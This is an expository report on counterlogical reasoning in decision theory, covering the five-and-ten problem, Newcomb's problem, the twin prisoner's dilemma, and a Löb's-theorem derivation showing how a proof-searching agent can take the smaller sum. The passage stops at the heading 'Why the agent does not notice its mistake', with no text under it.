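# Counterlogical reasoning in decision theory, and whether a choice can be independent of the utility function behind it

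## Choices computed from a utility function, and supposing a choice one will not make

Counterlogical reasoning is reasoning about what would be the case if something logically impossible were true. It enters decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, because an agent has to consider what would happen if it took the other options to see that one is best. Suppose a person cares only about money, can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and knows herself well enough to be sure that she will take the ten. She could reason that if she took the five, she would be five dollars richer. She could also reason that if she took the five, it would have to be because five dollars was worth more to her than ten, in which case the five would have been the better choice.

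The second answer is bad reasoning, though it is hard to say which step is wrong. In a variant from *5 and 10*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, the chooser knows that she maximises money, supposes that she takes the five, and concludes that five dollars must be more money than ten. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) has a milder variant, in which a person who imagines taking the five thinks "I'd have to be blind!" Each version explains the supposed choice by changing something else, whether her values, the worth of the notes or her eyesight. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the thought about blindness does no harm, because taking the five still looks bad and she still takes the ten. They worry instead about a formal reasoner that takes the five, knows that it is taking the five, and makes such absurd predictions about the ten that it never finds its mistake.

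### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function, which this report also calls an agent's "values", gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To compare gambles, the numbers must represent more than the order of the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets them by comparing outcomes with lotteries. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. We assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then find the lottery between those two cities that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has the utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This probability-weighted average is the lottery's expected utility.

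The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 leaves all the preferences unchanged, so an agent has different values only if it would rank some outcomes or gambles differently.

For the two notes the utilities can simply be 5 and 10. The general rule, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* if *a*) × U(*a* and *s*),

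where *a* is an act and the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*. Most of the trouble lies in the small word "if".

### The agent as a program

A deterministic program can take the person's place. It takes a utility function U and a description D of the situation, computes the expected utility of each available action, and returns the action with the highest. We write A(U, D) for the action it returns. Given the utilities 5 and 10 and an accurate description of the table, a program that works as intended returns "ten" every time.

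If a deterministic program returns "ten" on some input, anyone can carry it out by hand, each step following from the last, and get "ten" as well. Supposing that it returned "five" on the same input gives one calculation two different results, which is a contradiction of the same sort as 7 + 5 being 13. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from the point that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so it is unclear in what sense it could have taken any other.

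Some similar suppositions are consistent. A program that looks for the lowest utility would return "five", and so would the same program with a false description of the notes or with a utility function that ranks five dollars above ten. But these suppositions concern another agent or another input. Someone who reasons "five must have been worth more to me" has mistakenly replaced the impossible supposition with a possible one, that their utility function ranks five dollars above ten.

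*What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it (2010), reduces the set-up to two short programs. agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and world() calls agent() and returns the resulting utility. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so no uncertainty remains about either. It is still supposed to pick the best action by considering several, but the premise "agent() returns this action" contradicts the code for all but one of them.

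Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that people rarely need the impossible supposition. A person who says "my decision procedure" normally means whichever procedure she follows, and most people do not know which one that is. She can therefore suppose without contradiction that hers is one that returns "five". The supposition is contradictory only if she is certain which mathematical function she computes and certain that she would still compute it whatever it returned. Assuming both may be reasonable, Kocurek grants, for an artificial agent with access to its source code.

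Counterlogical reasoning is hard to avoid for an agent whose choice is computed from its utility function. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a standard probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that reasons with one and knows its own code should already know its own action. An agent with weaker logical powers may still work out what it will do. Kocurek's looser reading does not solve the puzzle about the notes either. Kocurek's notation treats the utility function as part of the situation, which stays fixed while the procedure varies. But if someone merely imagines "a procedure that returns five", nothing guarantees that the utility function stays fixed, and a procedure that serves other values is an obvious candidate.

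### Four meanings of "if I take the five"

The simplest "if" is the material conditional, in which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. For an agent that takes the ten, "I take the five" is false, so "if I take the five, I get five dollars" is true, but so are "if I take the five, I get a million dollars" and "if I take the five, I get nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of a woman who never touched a certain wire. In this sense of "if", it is true that if she touched it she got a shock, whether the wire was live or dead. This does little harm in mathematics but is dangerous as a guide to action. LessWrong describes an algorithm that reasons as follows: I will never take the five, so "I take the five" is false, so it implies any utility however high, so I should take the five. An agent that searches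 for proofs about its own actions can go wrong in a less obvious way, by proving that the ten is worth little.

Another candidate is conditional probability. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). A person who is unsure which note she will take can use it to conclude that, if she takes the five, she will very likely end up five dollars richer. Once she is certain she will take the ten, the probability that she takes the five is zero, and the quotient is 0/0, which is undefined. McCloone, Grützner and Stuart (2022), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, raise the same difficulty for any impossible A.

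If the agent is slightly unsure which action it will take, the conditional probabilities are defined, but they can still be a poor guide to choice. Both Soares and Fallenstein and Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would depart from its usual action only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. If the agent usually takes five dollars when it could take ten, then on learning that it had taken the ten, it should expect to have ten dollars and damaged circuits. If it considers the damage worse than losing five dollars, it will keep taking the five. The probabilities are correct, but they reflect what would have caused the agent to take the ten, when it needs to know what taking the ten would cause.

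An ordinary counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something false but possible were true. For example, if the person's hand had gone to the other note, she would have had five dollars instead of a million. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in those possible situations where A is true and which are otherwise most like the actual one. Counterfactuals differ from conditionals about what actually happened. If the ten-dollar note has gone from the table, "if Ann did not take it, someone else did" is certain, but "if Ann had not taken it, someone else would have" may well be false.

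A counterlogical is a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible, such as "if this program, run on this utility function and this description, had returned 'five', the agent would have five dollars". Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, first give a stricter definition, on which the negation of the "if" part must be valid in classical logic. The claim about the program meets that definition only if the program's code and the rules of arithmetic count as part of the "if". Demski and Garrabrant, like most people who write about agents of this kind, use the word in the wider sense. The standard account evaluates a counterfactual by considering possible situations in which its "if" part is true. A counterlogical has no such situations, so every counterlogical comes out true, including the one in which the agent gets a million dollars. Lewis accepted this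 result: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Philosophers disagree about whether he was right. But an agent cannot use this account to rank five dollars against ten, because it gives every impossible option every possible payoff.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Decision theorists have two main ways of filling in the "if" of expected utility, and neither was designed with impossible suppositions in mind.

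Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should do whatever would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Under this view, the agent evaluates an act using the probabilities it would have after learning that it had done the act, a method called evidential conditioning.

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should do whatever would bring about the best outcome. The agent evaluates each act by what would happen if they did it, without changing the probability of anything the act cannot influence.

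In everyday cases the two agree. They part in Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The payoffs in dollars are:

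| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential agent conditions on its choice, so it values the opaque box alone at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars and both boxes at 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, and it takes one box. A causal agent reasons that the million is already there or not, with some probability *q* that it is. One box is then worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and both are worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so the causal agent takes both for every value of *q*. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the debate, that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality.

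The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself has the same structure. Soares and Fallenstein take two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, and each cares only about its own payoff:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent's action has no causal effect on the copy's. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, a causal agent assigns 2*p* to cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 to defecting. It therefore defects whatever *p* is. An evidential agent that is still undecided treats its own action as conclusive evidence of the copy's, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

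Many decision theorists defend defection even here. Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal calculation gives weight to outcomes in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, although two runs of the same program on the same input cannot differ. They favour having the agent suppose first that the shared algorithm returns "cooperate", so that both agents cooperate, and then that it returns "defect", so that both defect. This keeps the copies' actions linked, but the algorithm returns only one of the two outputs, so at least one of the suppositions is counterlogical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares and Benjamin Levinstein later developed functional decision theory, which relies on such suppositions. According to Kocurek, its proponents concede that they lack a satisfactory theory of them.

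### From predictors to source code

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. Stalnaker proposed the causal treatment in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in a paper published in 1978. They also observed, as Lewis did in 1979, that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each twin. This work was about how a choice bears on facts outside it, such as a prediction or another player's act.

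Around 2010 a group of writers, many of them on LessWrong, turned to agents that are programs and can reason about their own code. Such an agent's own choice is one of the facts it reasons about. The two-program model by cousin_it builds on ideas that its author credits to Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky. Demski and Garrabrant trace the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between two notes, to work by Benja Fallenstein in 2013. They describe Newcomb's problem as involving several pieces of the world that behave like the agent. The five-and-ten problem involves only one, with no predictor or second player, but an agent that knows its own program can still fail to pick the larger sum.

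## What it means for a choice to be independent of the values behind it

A choice can depend on a utility function, and a utility function can also depend on a choice. In the program A(U, D), the values produce the choice, so changing U may change the note the program returns. The values depend on the choice when, for example, someone decides whether to take a drug that will change what she enjoys. This raises the question of whether her choice should be judged by her old values or her new ones.

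A person who thinks "if I took the five, five dollars would have to be worth more to me" is reasoning back from a choice to the values that would have produced it. Taking the five would not change her values. A bystander who sees a stranger pass up ten dollars for five can reasonably make the same inference, but the chooser makes a mistake if she uses it to work out what taking the five is worth.

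### Three strengths of independence

Under the independence requirement, supposing a different choice must not change the utility function the agent uses to judge the choice. If the agent is unsure of its own values, supposing an act must not change the probability of any utility function it might have: P(U = *u* if *a*) = P(U = *u*) for every act *a* and every such utility function *u*.

Two stronger conditions are easy to confuse with this one:

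- The choice is no evidence about the utility function. In symbols, P(U = *u* given *a*) = P(U = *u*), where "given" stands for ordinary conditional probability.
- The choice and the utility function share no determinant, so that nothing which helps to settle one helps to settle the other. In a finite factored set, which describes possibilities as combinations of basic factors, this is orthogonality: the smallest sets of factors that settle the two variables do not overlap.

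Two facts can be probabilistically independent even when the same thing helps determine both. If someone tosses two fair coins, the result of the first coin is no evidence about whether the two will match, even though the first toss determines that result and helps determine whether they match.

A competent maximiser who might have had other values cannot meet either of the stronger conditions. Suppose she might have either of two utility functions, which rank different acts highest. If she always takes the act she ranks highest, her act reveals which function she has. Her choice and her values also share a determinant, because whatever gave her those values helped to settle what she chose. She could meet both conditions by tossing a coin for the notes, but then her values would play no part in the choice. She can still meet the independence requirement, because it restricts what she supposes,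 not what her choice in fact depends on.

An agent that is uncertain of its own values can evaluate its options differently depending on whether it treats its choice as evidence about those values. For example, with probability 0.99 an agent values a five-dollar note at 5 and a ten-dollar note at 10, and with probability 0.01 it values them at 10 and 5. It always picks the note it values more. If it conditions on taking the five, it becomes certain that it has the unusual values, so the five is worth 10. If it conditions on taking the ten, it becomes certain that it has the usual values, so the ten is also worth 10. If it instead keeps the original probabilities, the five is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05, and the ten is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95.

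| How the agent supposes the act | Expected utility of the five | Expected utility of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 10 | 10 |
| Holding the values at their original probabilities | 5.05 | 9.95 |

Conditioning gives no guidance because the two options tie, and even the tie depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. We could double the unusual values to 20 and 10 without changing any preferences. Under conditioning, the five would then be worth 20 and the ten 10, so we would choose the five. If we instead hold the values at their original probabilities, the doubled values make the five worth 5.15 and the ten 10. This method also needs a common scale for the two utility functions, but the five comes out ahead only if we multiply the original unusual values by more than 99.

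The more reliably an agent acts on its values, the less it learns by conditioning about which note to take. If the agent picks the wrong note one time in ten, whatever its values, conditioning puts the five at about 5.42 and the ten at about 9.99. If it picks the wrong note one time in ten thousand, the figures are about 9.95 and 10.

The figures 5.05 and 9.95 apply to an agent that cannot look up its own utility function. An agent that can should judge the notes by the values it finds there. Under the independence requirement, it should keep using those values when it imagines taking the other note.

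The independence requirement concerns what one agent should suppose, so it is different from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The requirement also leaves open how to score gambles, since someone who rejects expected utility still has to decide what else would be different if she took the other note.

### The roof and the tyres

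Advice can be bad even when it keeps a person's values fixed. Gallow (2022) uses a dialogue that goes back to the philosopher Frank Jackson in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. Two people stand on a tall building with no safety net below. One tells the other that she would die if she jumped from so high up. The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net and she would live.

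The first speaker holds fixed the missing net, while the second holds fixed her wish to live and lets the street below vary. Her claim is a backtracking counterfactual, in which a difference at one time implies an earlier difference, since the net would have to be there before she jumped. Jackson thought that she had confused two kinds of conditional and that her claim, read as a counterfactual, is false. Gallow thinks that both speakers can be right, because they hold different things fixed and so make different claims. Her claim is a fair answer to the question of what could have led her to jump. It could kill her if she used it to decide whether to jump, but it still meets the independence requirement because her values are the same in the imagined case as in the actual one.

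A professor who trusts his own judgement might reason in a similar way when he asks what would happen if he slashed his own car's tyres. He thinks he would never do that without a good reason, so he must have needed an excuse to miss an engagement, which would make slashing them a good idea. Here he keeps his values and changes his situation. He could also imagine that he had come to hate the car, but that would change his values, which the requirement forbids. Either way, he keeps the belief that he chooses well, so any act he imagines will look sensible. But he wanted to know about slashing the tyres this afternoon, when he likes the car and has no engagement to avoid, and that would be a loss.

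As with a program, an agent's choice can differ only if its values, its situation or its rule for choosing also differs. The woman on the roof imagines a different situation, and someone who imagines that her hand slips is imagining a different rule. The independence requirement excludes only a change of values. To get usable advice, an agent must also hold fixed the parts of its situation that its choice does not affect, such as the empty street or the professor's diary.

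### Gallow's theory and its gap

Gallow calls a conditional a "causal counterfactual" if it holds fixed everything its "if" part does not causally influence. Suppose someone turns down a one-dollar bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Let *B* be 1 if she bets and 0 if not, let *H* be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let her winnings be *W* = *B* × *H*. To find what she would have won by betting, we set *B* to 1 and leave *H* at 1, because her betting has no influence on the coin. *W* is then 1, so she would have won a dollar. If the variable we set has causes in the model, we first cut it off from them. A choice can therefore change while the utility function that normally produces it stays the same, as the independence requirement demands.

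Gallow designed the theory for a puzzle about determinism. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the initial state of the universe together settle what a person chooses. Yet it seems true that if she had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial state would have been the same. On the usual theories, at least one of these claims is false. Lewis accepted that there would have been a small breach of the laws shortly before the choice, while Cian Dorr accepts that the past would have been slightly different all the way back.

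Gallow uses a pair of bets to show a problem with the view that the past would have been different had you chosen differently. You are certain that the universe began in a state *c*. The first bet pays $10 if it did and nothing if it did not, and the second pays $1 if it did and $11 if it did not. You should obviously take the first. But on this view, if you take the first bet, you must think that the second would have paid $11, and if you take the second, you must think that the first would have paid nothing. A causal decision theorist who accepts the view therefore has to recommend the second bet. An analogous pair of bets raises a similar problem for Lewis's view that the laws would have been breached.

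Gallow uses two models to keep both the intuition that the laws would have been the same if we had chosen differently and the intuition that the initial state would have been the same. One model contains the choice and the initial state, and the other contains the choice and the laws. In each, we can change the choice and hold the other variable fixed. No correct model contains all three variables, because Gallow requires that every combination of their values be possible, and a different choice under the same laws and initial state is impossible. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the laws and the initial state would both have been the same if the choice had been different. Gallow accepts this and doubts whether anyone should extend the theory to cover it.

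Wolfgang Schwarz is not convinced by Gallow's theory. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), he writes that he would have expected any two correct partial models of the world to fit together into a larger one. He also argues that their failure to do so causes a problem for betting. Under Gallow's theory, an agent should accept a deal that pays $1 if the laws hold and costs $1 if they do not, and should accept the same kind of deal on the initial state. But if she is offered a deal that pays $2 if both facts hold, $1 if only one does and nothing if neither does, the theory doesn't settle whether she should accept. Schwarz asks how she could be rationally required to accept the first two deals but not the last.

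Schwarz also objects to Gallow's argument that choices have no influence on the laws. The argument requires that the situations "not too different" from the actual one include some in which the same choice came about in a slightly different way. Schwarz sees no independent reason to include them, and asks what happens if we describe the act so precisely that it could have come about in only one way. Gallow replied in the comments that an act described so precisely is not among the agent's options, and that small differences elsewhere in the world would supply the extra situations anyway. That reply seems adequate for decision theory. The objection about combined bets is harder to meet, and it also applies to programs. A program's code, utility function and description of the situation together determine its output, so by Gallow's condition no correct model can contain all of them along with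 the output. The theory allows us to say that the values would have been the same if the program had returned "five", but not that the values, the code and the description would all have been the same, as the counterlogical supposition requires.

Holding fixed everything a choice does not affect can also lead to bad advice. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses an example from Arif Ahmed in which a person who is certain of determinism decides whether to raise her arm. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together ensure that she will not raise it.

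| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| She keeps it down | +$1 | −$10 |

She has no influence over P. If she holds P fixed, raising her arm is better by $9 in both columns. But P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so she is sure to lose $1 if she raises it and gain $1 if she keeps it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down. Kment holds that an agent should use evidential conditioning to the extent that it believes facts outside its influence determine its act, and causal reasoning to the extent that it believes they do not. The agent with uncertain values has its act determined by its values and rule, so this advice would seem to bring back the tie at 10, unless the agent judges both notes by a single utility function.

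### Agents who know their own desires

Some defenders of evidential decision theory have looked for independence in self-knowledge rather than in a special sense of "if". *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains their argument, called the tickle defence, through Newcomb's problem. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. Ellery Eells argued that a reflective agent always has something like a tickle in her own beliefs and desires. He reasoned that if she is rational, any common cause of the prediction and her choice must affect her choice through those beliefs and desires, so once she knows them, her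 choice is no further evidence about the box.

The defence is simpler still when the question is about the agent's values, because someone who already knows what she wants cannot learn it from what she does. If the agent with uncertain values learns by introspection that it values the notes at 5 and 10, it will keep that belief when it supposes that it takes the five. Conditioning then gives a value of 5 for the five and 10 for the ten. This removes the tie without any causal or counterfactual conditional, provided that the agent knows its values before it conditions.

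If the self-knowledge has to come from deliberation, the result is less certain. Huttegger reports that Brian Skyrms modelled an evidential agent who moves towards whichever act currently looks better. While she is undecided, her act is strong evidence about what is in the box, so she moves towards taking one box. As she becomes sure of what she will do, this evidence weakens until the extra thousand dollars matters more, and she moves back. She can get stuck when she is almost sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Huttegger answers that she has no reason to stop reflecting while her act is still evidence about the box. If she continues until it no longer is, she takes both boxes.

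Losing the link does not guarantee a good choice, however. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines someone in a cinema who would like popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She believes that a signal too brief to notice flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that she will go to the lobby only if the signal influences her. Going would be a near-certain sign of popcorn, so conditioning on her act favors going. The surer she becomes that she will go, the surer she becomes that there is popcorn. Her act eventually stops being evidence about the popcorn, but only because her deliberation has already convinced her that there is some.

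An agent can convince itself that it has certain values in the same way. Suppose the agent with uncertain values notices that it is inclined to take the five. It believes that it always picks its best option, so it treats the inclination as evidence that it has the unusual values. As it becomes certain that it will take the five, its probability for those values rises from 0.01 to 1. Its choice then gives it no new evidence about its values, but only because it has already changed its beliefs about them to fit the choice.

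Some agents cannot observe their own utility functions. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (Demski 2017) describes a population of robots, half of which like smoking and gain 10 from it, while the other half lose 1, the cost of the tobacco. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes. Each robot uses its utility function to calculate what to do, but the part that forms its beliefs cannot access the function or observe the calculation, so the robot can learn its tastes only from its acts. Suppose exactly the robots that like smoking smoked. A robot that likes smoking and conditions on its act would then compare −90 for smoking with 0 for abstaining. It would abstain, although abstaining does not take it off the list. If it instead holds its chance of being on the list at one half for both acts,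 it compares −40 for smoking with −50 for abstaining, and smokes.

Demski takes this as an argument for causal reasoning, but a reader of the post replied with an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a robot that likes smoking gains 10 from it if the hunter will destroy it anyway, loses 90 if it survives and becomes ill, and gets 0 from abstaining. If it holds its probability of being on the list at one half, the expected value of smoking is −40, so it abstains. Yet no other kind of robot would ever have a reason to smoke, so a robot that found smoking worthwhile could infer that it was on the list and would gain 10 by smoking. Another reader thought abstaining was correct for an agent with no access to its tastes. Demski wanted a rule that would let an agent use what an act reveals about its values without thinking that the act controls them. He offered one that he called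 somewhat contrived and that works only for choices between two acts. An agent ignorant of its own values may therefore ignore real information about them if it holds them at their original probabilities.

An agent that knows its values avoids that problem, but it faces another if it also knows its decision rule. It can then deduce that it will take the ten, so conditioning on taking the five is again undefined. The tickle defence therefore works only for an agent that knows what it wants but is still unsure what it will do. When Huttegger meets a zero probability in his model of Newcomb's problem, he looks at how the conditional probabilities behave as the probability of the act approaches zero. If we do the same for the two notes, the value of taking the five approaches 5 if the agent attributes the tiny remaining chance of taking it to a slip of the hand, and 10 if the agent attributes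 that chance to having been wrong about its own values. To prefer the first explanation, the agent must already have decided to keep its values fixed.

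## The five-and-ten problem: how a proof-searching agent takes the smaller sum

People use the name "five-and-ten problem" for two arguments. In the informal version, someone who knows that she maximises money supposes that she takes the five and concludes that the five must be worth more. This breaks the independence requirement directly, because she infers what the notes are worth from the choice. In the formal version, a program proves from its own code that taking the ten would bring it nothing, so it takes the five. This argument doesn't alter the agent's values, but it is wrong about what a choice would lead to.

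### Inferring the worth of a note from the choice

In the informal argument, an agent starts from two premises, "I always take the option I value most" and "I take the five". She infers that she values the five most, then uses these new values to judge the act she inferred them from. In LessWrong's wording, she keeps wanting money and revises her arithmetic instead, but her score for the five still comes from supposing that she takes it.

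She could instead give up her belief that she maximises money. A commenter on the post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, and that a person who takes five dollars over ten has learned that it is false of her. The notes are then still worth 5 and 10 dollars, and she can see that taking the five is the worse choice. This is less useful to a program that can read its own code, because the program may be able to prove that it maximises.

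In LessWrong's other version, sometimes called the "heavy ghost problem", the algorithm takes the five because it has proved that it will never take it. It has therefore proved something false about itself, which a program with sound axioms cannot do. This fits the entry's caveat that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it can deduce about itself. Demski and Garrabrant's example is more troubling because everything their agent proves is true.

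### Why an agent would search for proofs about itself

The agent in Soares and Fallenstein's example is based on a serious proposal. To make the suppositions they favour for the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent must work out what its output implies for every copy and prediction of itself. A diagram of these connections would have to show every copy, even one written in a different programming language. But a description of the environment is itself a program, so the agent can instead search for proofs of sentences such as "if my algorithm returns this, the environment returns that". The proof has to account for any copy of the agent hidden in the environment, so nobody needs to identify the copies beforehand.

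Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the method with a blackmailer who holds a copy of the agent's original code. He threatens the agent with a loss of $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, but he makes the threat only if he predicts that it will pay. The agent considers the possible results from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. It finds no proof that it loses nothing if it pays, since an agent that pays receives the threat. It does find a proof that it loses nothing if it refuses, since the blackmailer's copy would also refuse and he would not make the threat, so the agent refuses. The "if" in these proofs is the material conditional, and here it leads to the choice that Soares and Fallenstein want.

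### The agent and its universe

Demski and Garrabrant apply the same idea to the two notes. Their example consists of two short programs, which in readable form are:

```
agent():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(agent() = 5  → universe() = x) and
         (agent() = 10 → universe() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:
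        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

universe():
    if agent() = 10:  return 10
    if agent() = 5:   return 5
```

The arrow is the material conditional. The universe returns the payoff, which is the value of the note the agent takes. Each program can refer to its own code and the other's through quining, a standard programming trick.

The agent looks sensible. It takes the five only if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise it takes the ten by default. Since the ten in fact pays more, one would expect the search to fail. Whether it does depends on which sentences of the required form are true, and that depends on what the agent does:

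| What the agent takes | Values of x that make the sentence true | Values of y that make the sentence true |
|---|---|---|
| The five | 5 | 0, 5 or 10 |
| The ten | 0, 5 or 10 | 10 |

If the agent takes the ten, no true sentence has x greater than y, so a sound search finds nothing and the agent takes the ten, as assumed. If the agent takes the five, the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0 is true, and if the agent has found a proof of it, the agent takes the five, again as assumed. Either choice is therefore consistent with a quick reading of the code, and we need a theorem of logic to settle which one the agent makes.

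### Löb's theorem

□X means "X is provable", or that some finite proof in a chosen formal system ends in X. The system is usually Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so □X is itself a statement about numbers and can appear in the system's proofs.

It is natural to think that anything provable is true, or □X → X. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system can prove this about a sentence only if it can already prove the sentence itself. In words, if you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then you can prove P. In symbols:

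□(□P → P) → □P

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false but nobody knows it. It still seems safe to claim that if the hypothesis is provable, it is true. But if a proof system could prove that claim, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

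The theorem follows because formal systems of this kind contain sentences about their own provability. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, so it can prove P. This gives □S → □P. If the system also proves □P → P, it can combine the two to get □S → P, which is equivalent to S. The system has therefore proved S, so it can prove □S, and from S and □S it can prove P.

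Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of artificial agents. In the passage quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), he explains that the theorem illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm counts its own output as part of the universe, as the agent with the two notes does.

### The derivation

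Let P be the sentence "if agent() = 5, then universe() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then universe() = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof of P. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent returns 5.
3. Since the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. Since the agent returns 5, "agent() = 10" is false. A material conditional with a false "if" part is true, so "if agent() = 10, then universe() = 0" is true. This is the second half of P.
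5. So if P is provable, P is true: □P → P.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, so the formal system can carry them out as well. It therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The agent finds a proof of P, as in step 2, and takes the five.

The material conditional causes the failure at step 4. The universe program never pays 0 for taking the ten. The 0 appears only because a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever number follows. The agent's values don't change, since it always prefers more money to less. Adding "and the agent's utility function is the same as ever" to the second half of P would not help, because the longer sentence would be true for the same reason. An agent can therefore meet the independence requirement exactly as stated and still take the five.

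The underlying argument is simpler. The agent returns either 5 or 10. If it returns 5, P is true. If it returns 10, P is false, because the payoff is then 10 and P implies that it is 0. So P is true exactly when the agent takes the five. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes this point with a person who can drink coffee, with utility 1, or kill herself, with utility −100, and who adopts the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I will; otherwise I will drink coffee". A proof that she will kill herself would make its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The rule is clearly terrible, since a proof that she will do something is no reason to do it. The agent with the notes follows the same rule, but the talk of payoffs makes this harder to see.

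*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2, arguing that the agent cannot be sure of acting on a proof of P merely because one exists, since it might first find a different proof that makes it stop and take the ten. This would be a gap in the argument for an agent that acts on whichever comparison it proves first, but Demski and Garrabrant's agent acts only on proofs with x > y, and every such proof makes it return 5. The post replies that an agent set up this way is doomed from the start and so not very interesting. Demski and Garrabrant partly concede this, admitting they "slightly cheated" by making the ten the default. For an agent that treats the two options more evenly, the result depends on the order of the search.

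### How long the search must be

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but the agent gives up at some point. If it gives up before it reaches a proof of P, step 2 fails and it takes the ten. To show that a limited search can be enough, one needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch supplies. Write □ₖX for "X has a proof of at most k characters". In place of a single sentence P, take a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k, and a function f that grows fast enough. If the system proves, for all k at once, that

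□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k.

In the case of the two notes, p(k) can be the sentence P about an agent that checks all proofs of up to f(k) characters. Under Critch's conditions on the proof system, p(k) is true for every k above the threshold. Since p(k) is true only if the agent takes the five, the agent takes the five for every such k. An agent too limited to find any proof gets more money, because it takes the ten.

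Self-fulfilling proofs are not bad in themselves, and in Critch's own example they lead to cooperation. Two programs called FairBot play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. If the maximum length is large enough, both programs find the proof and cooperate, even though each seems to have to wait for the other, which would make both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question without hints, himself included, got it wrong at first. FairBot does well because it responds to its proof by cooperating, whereas the agent with the notes responds to its proof by taking the smaller note.

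### Why the agent does not notice its mistake

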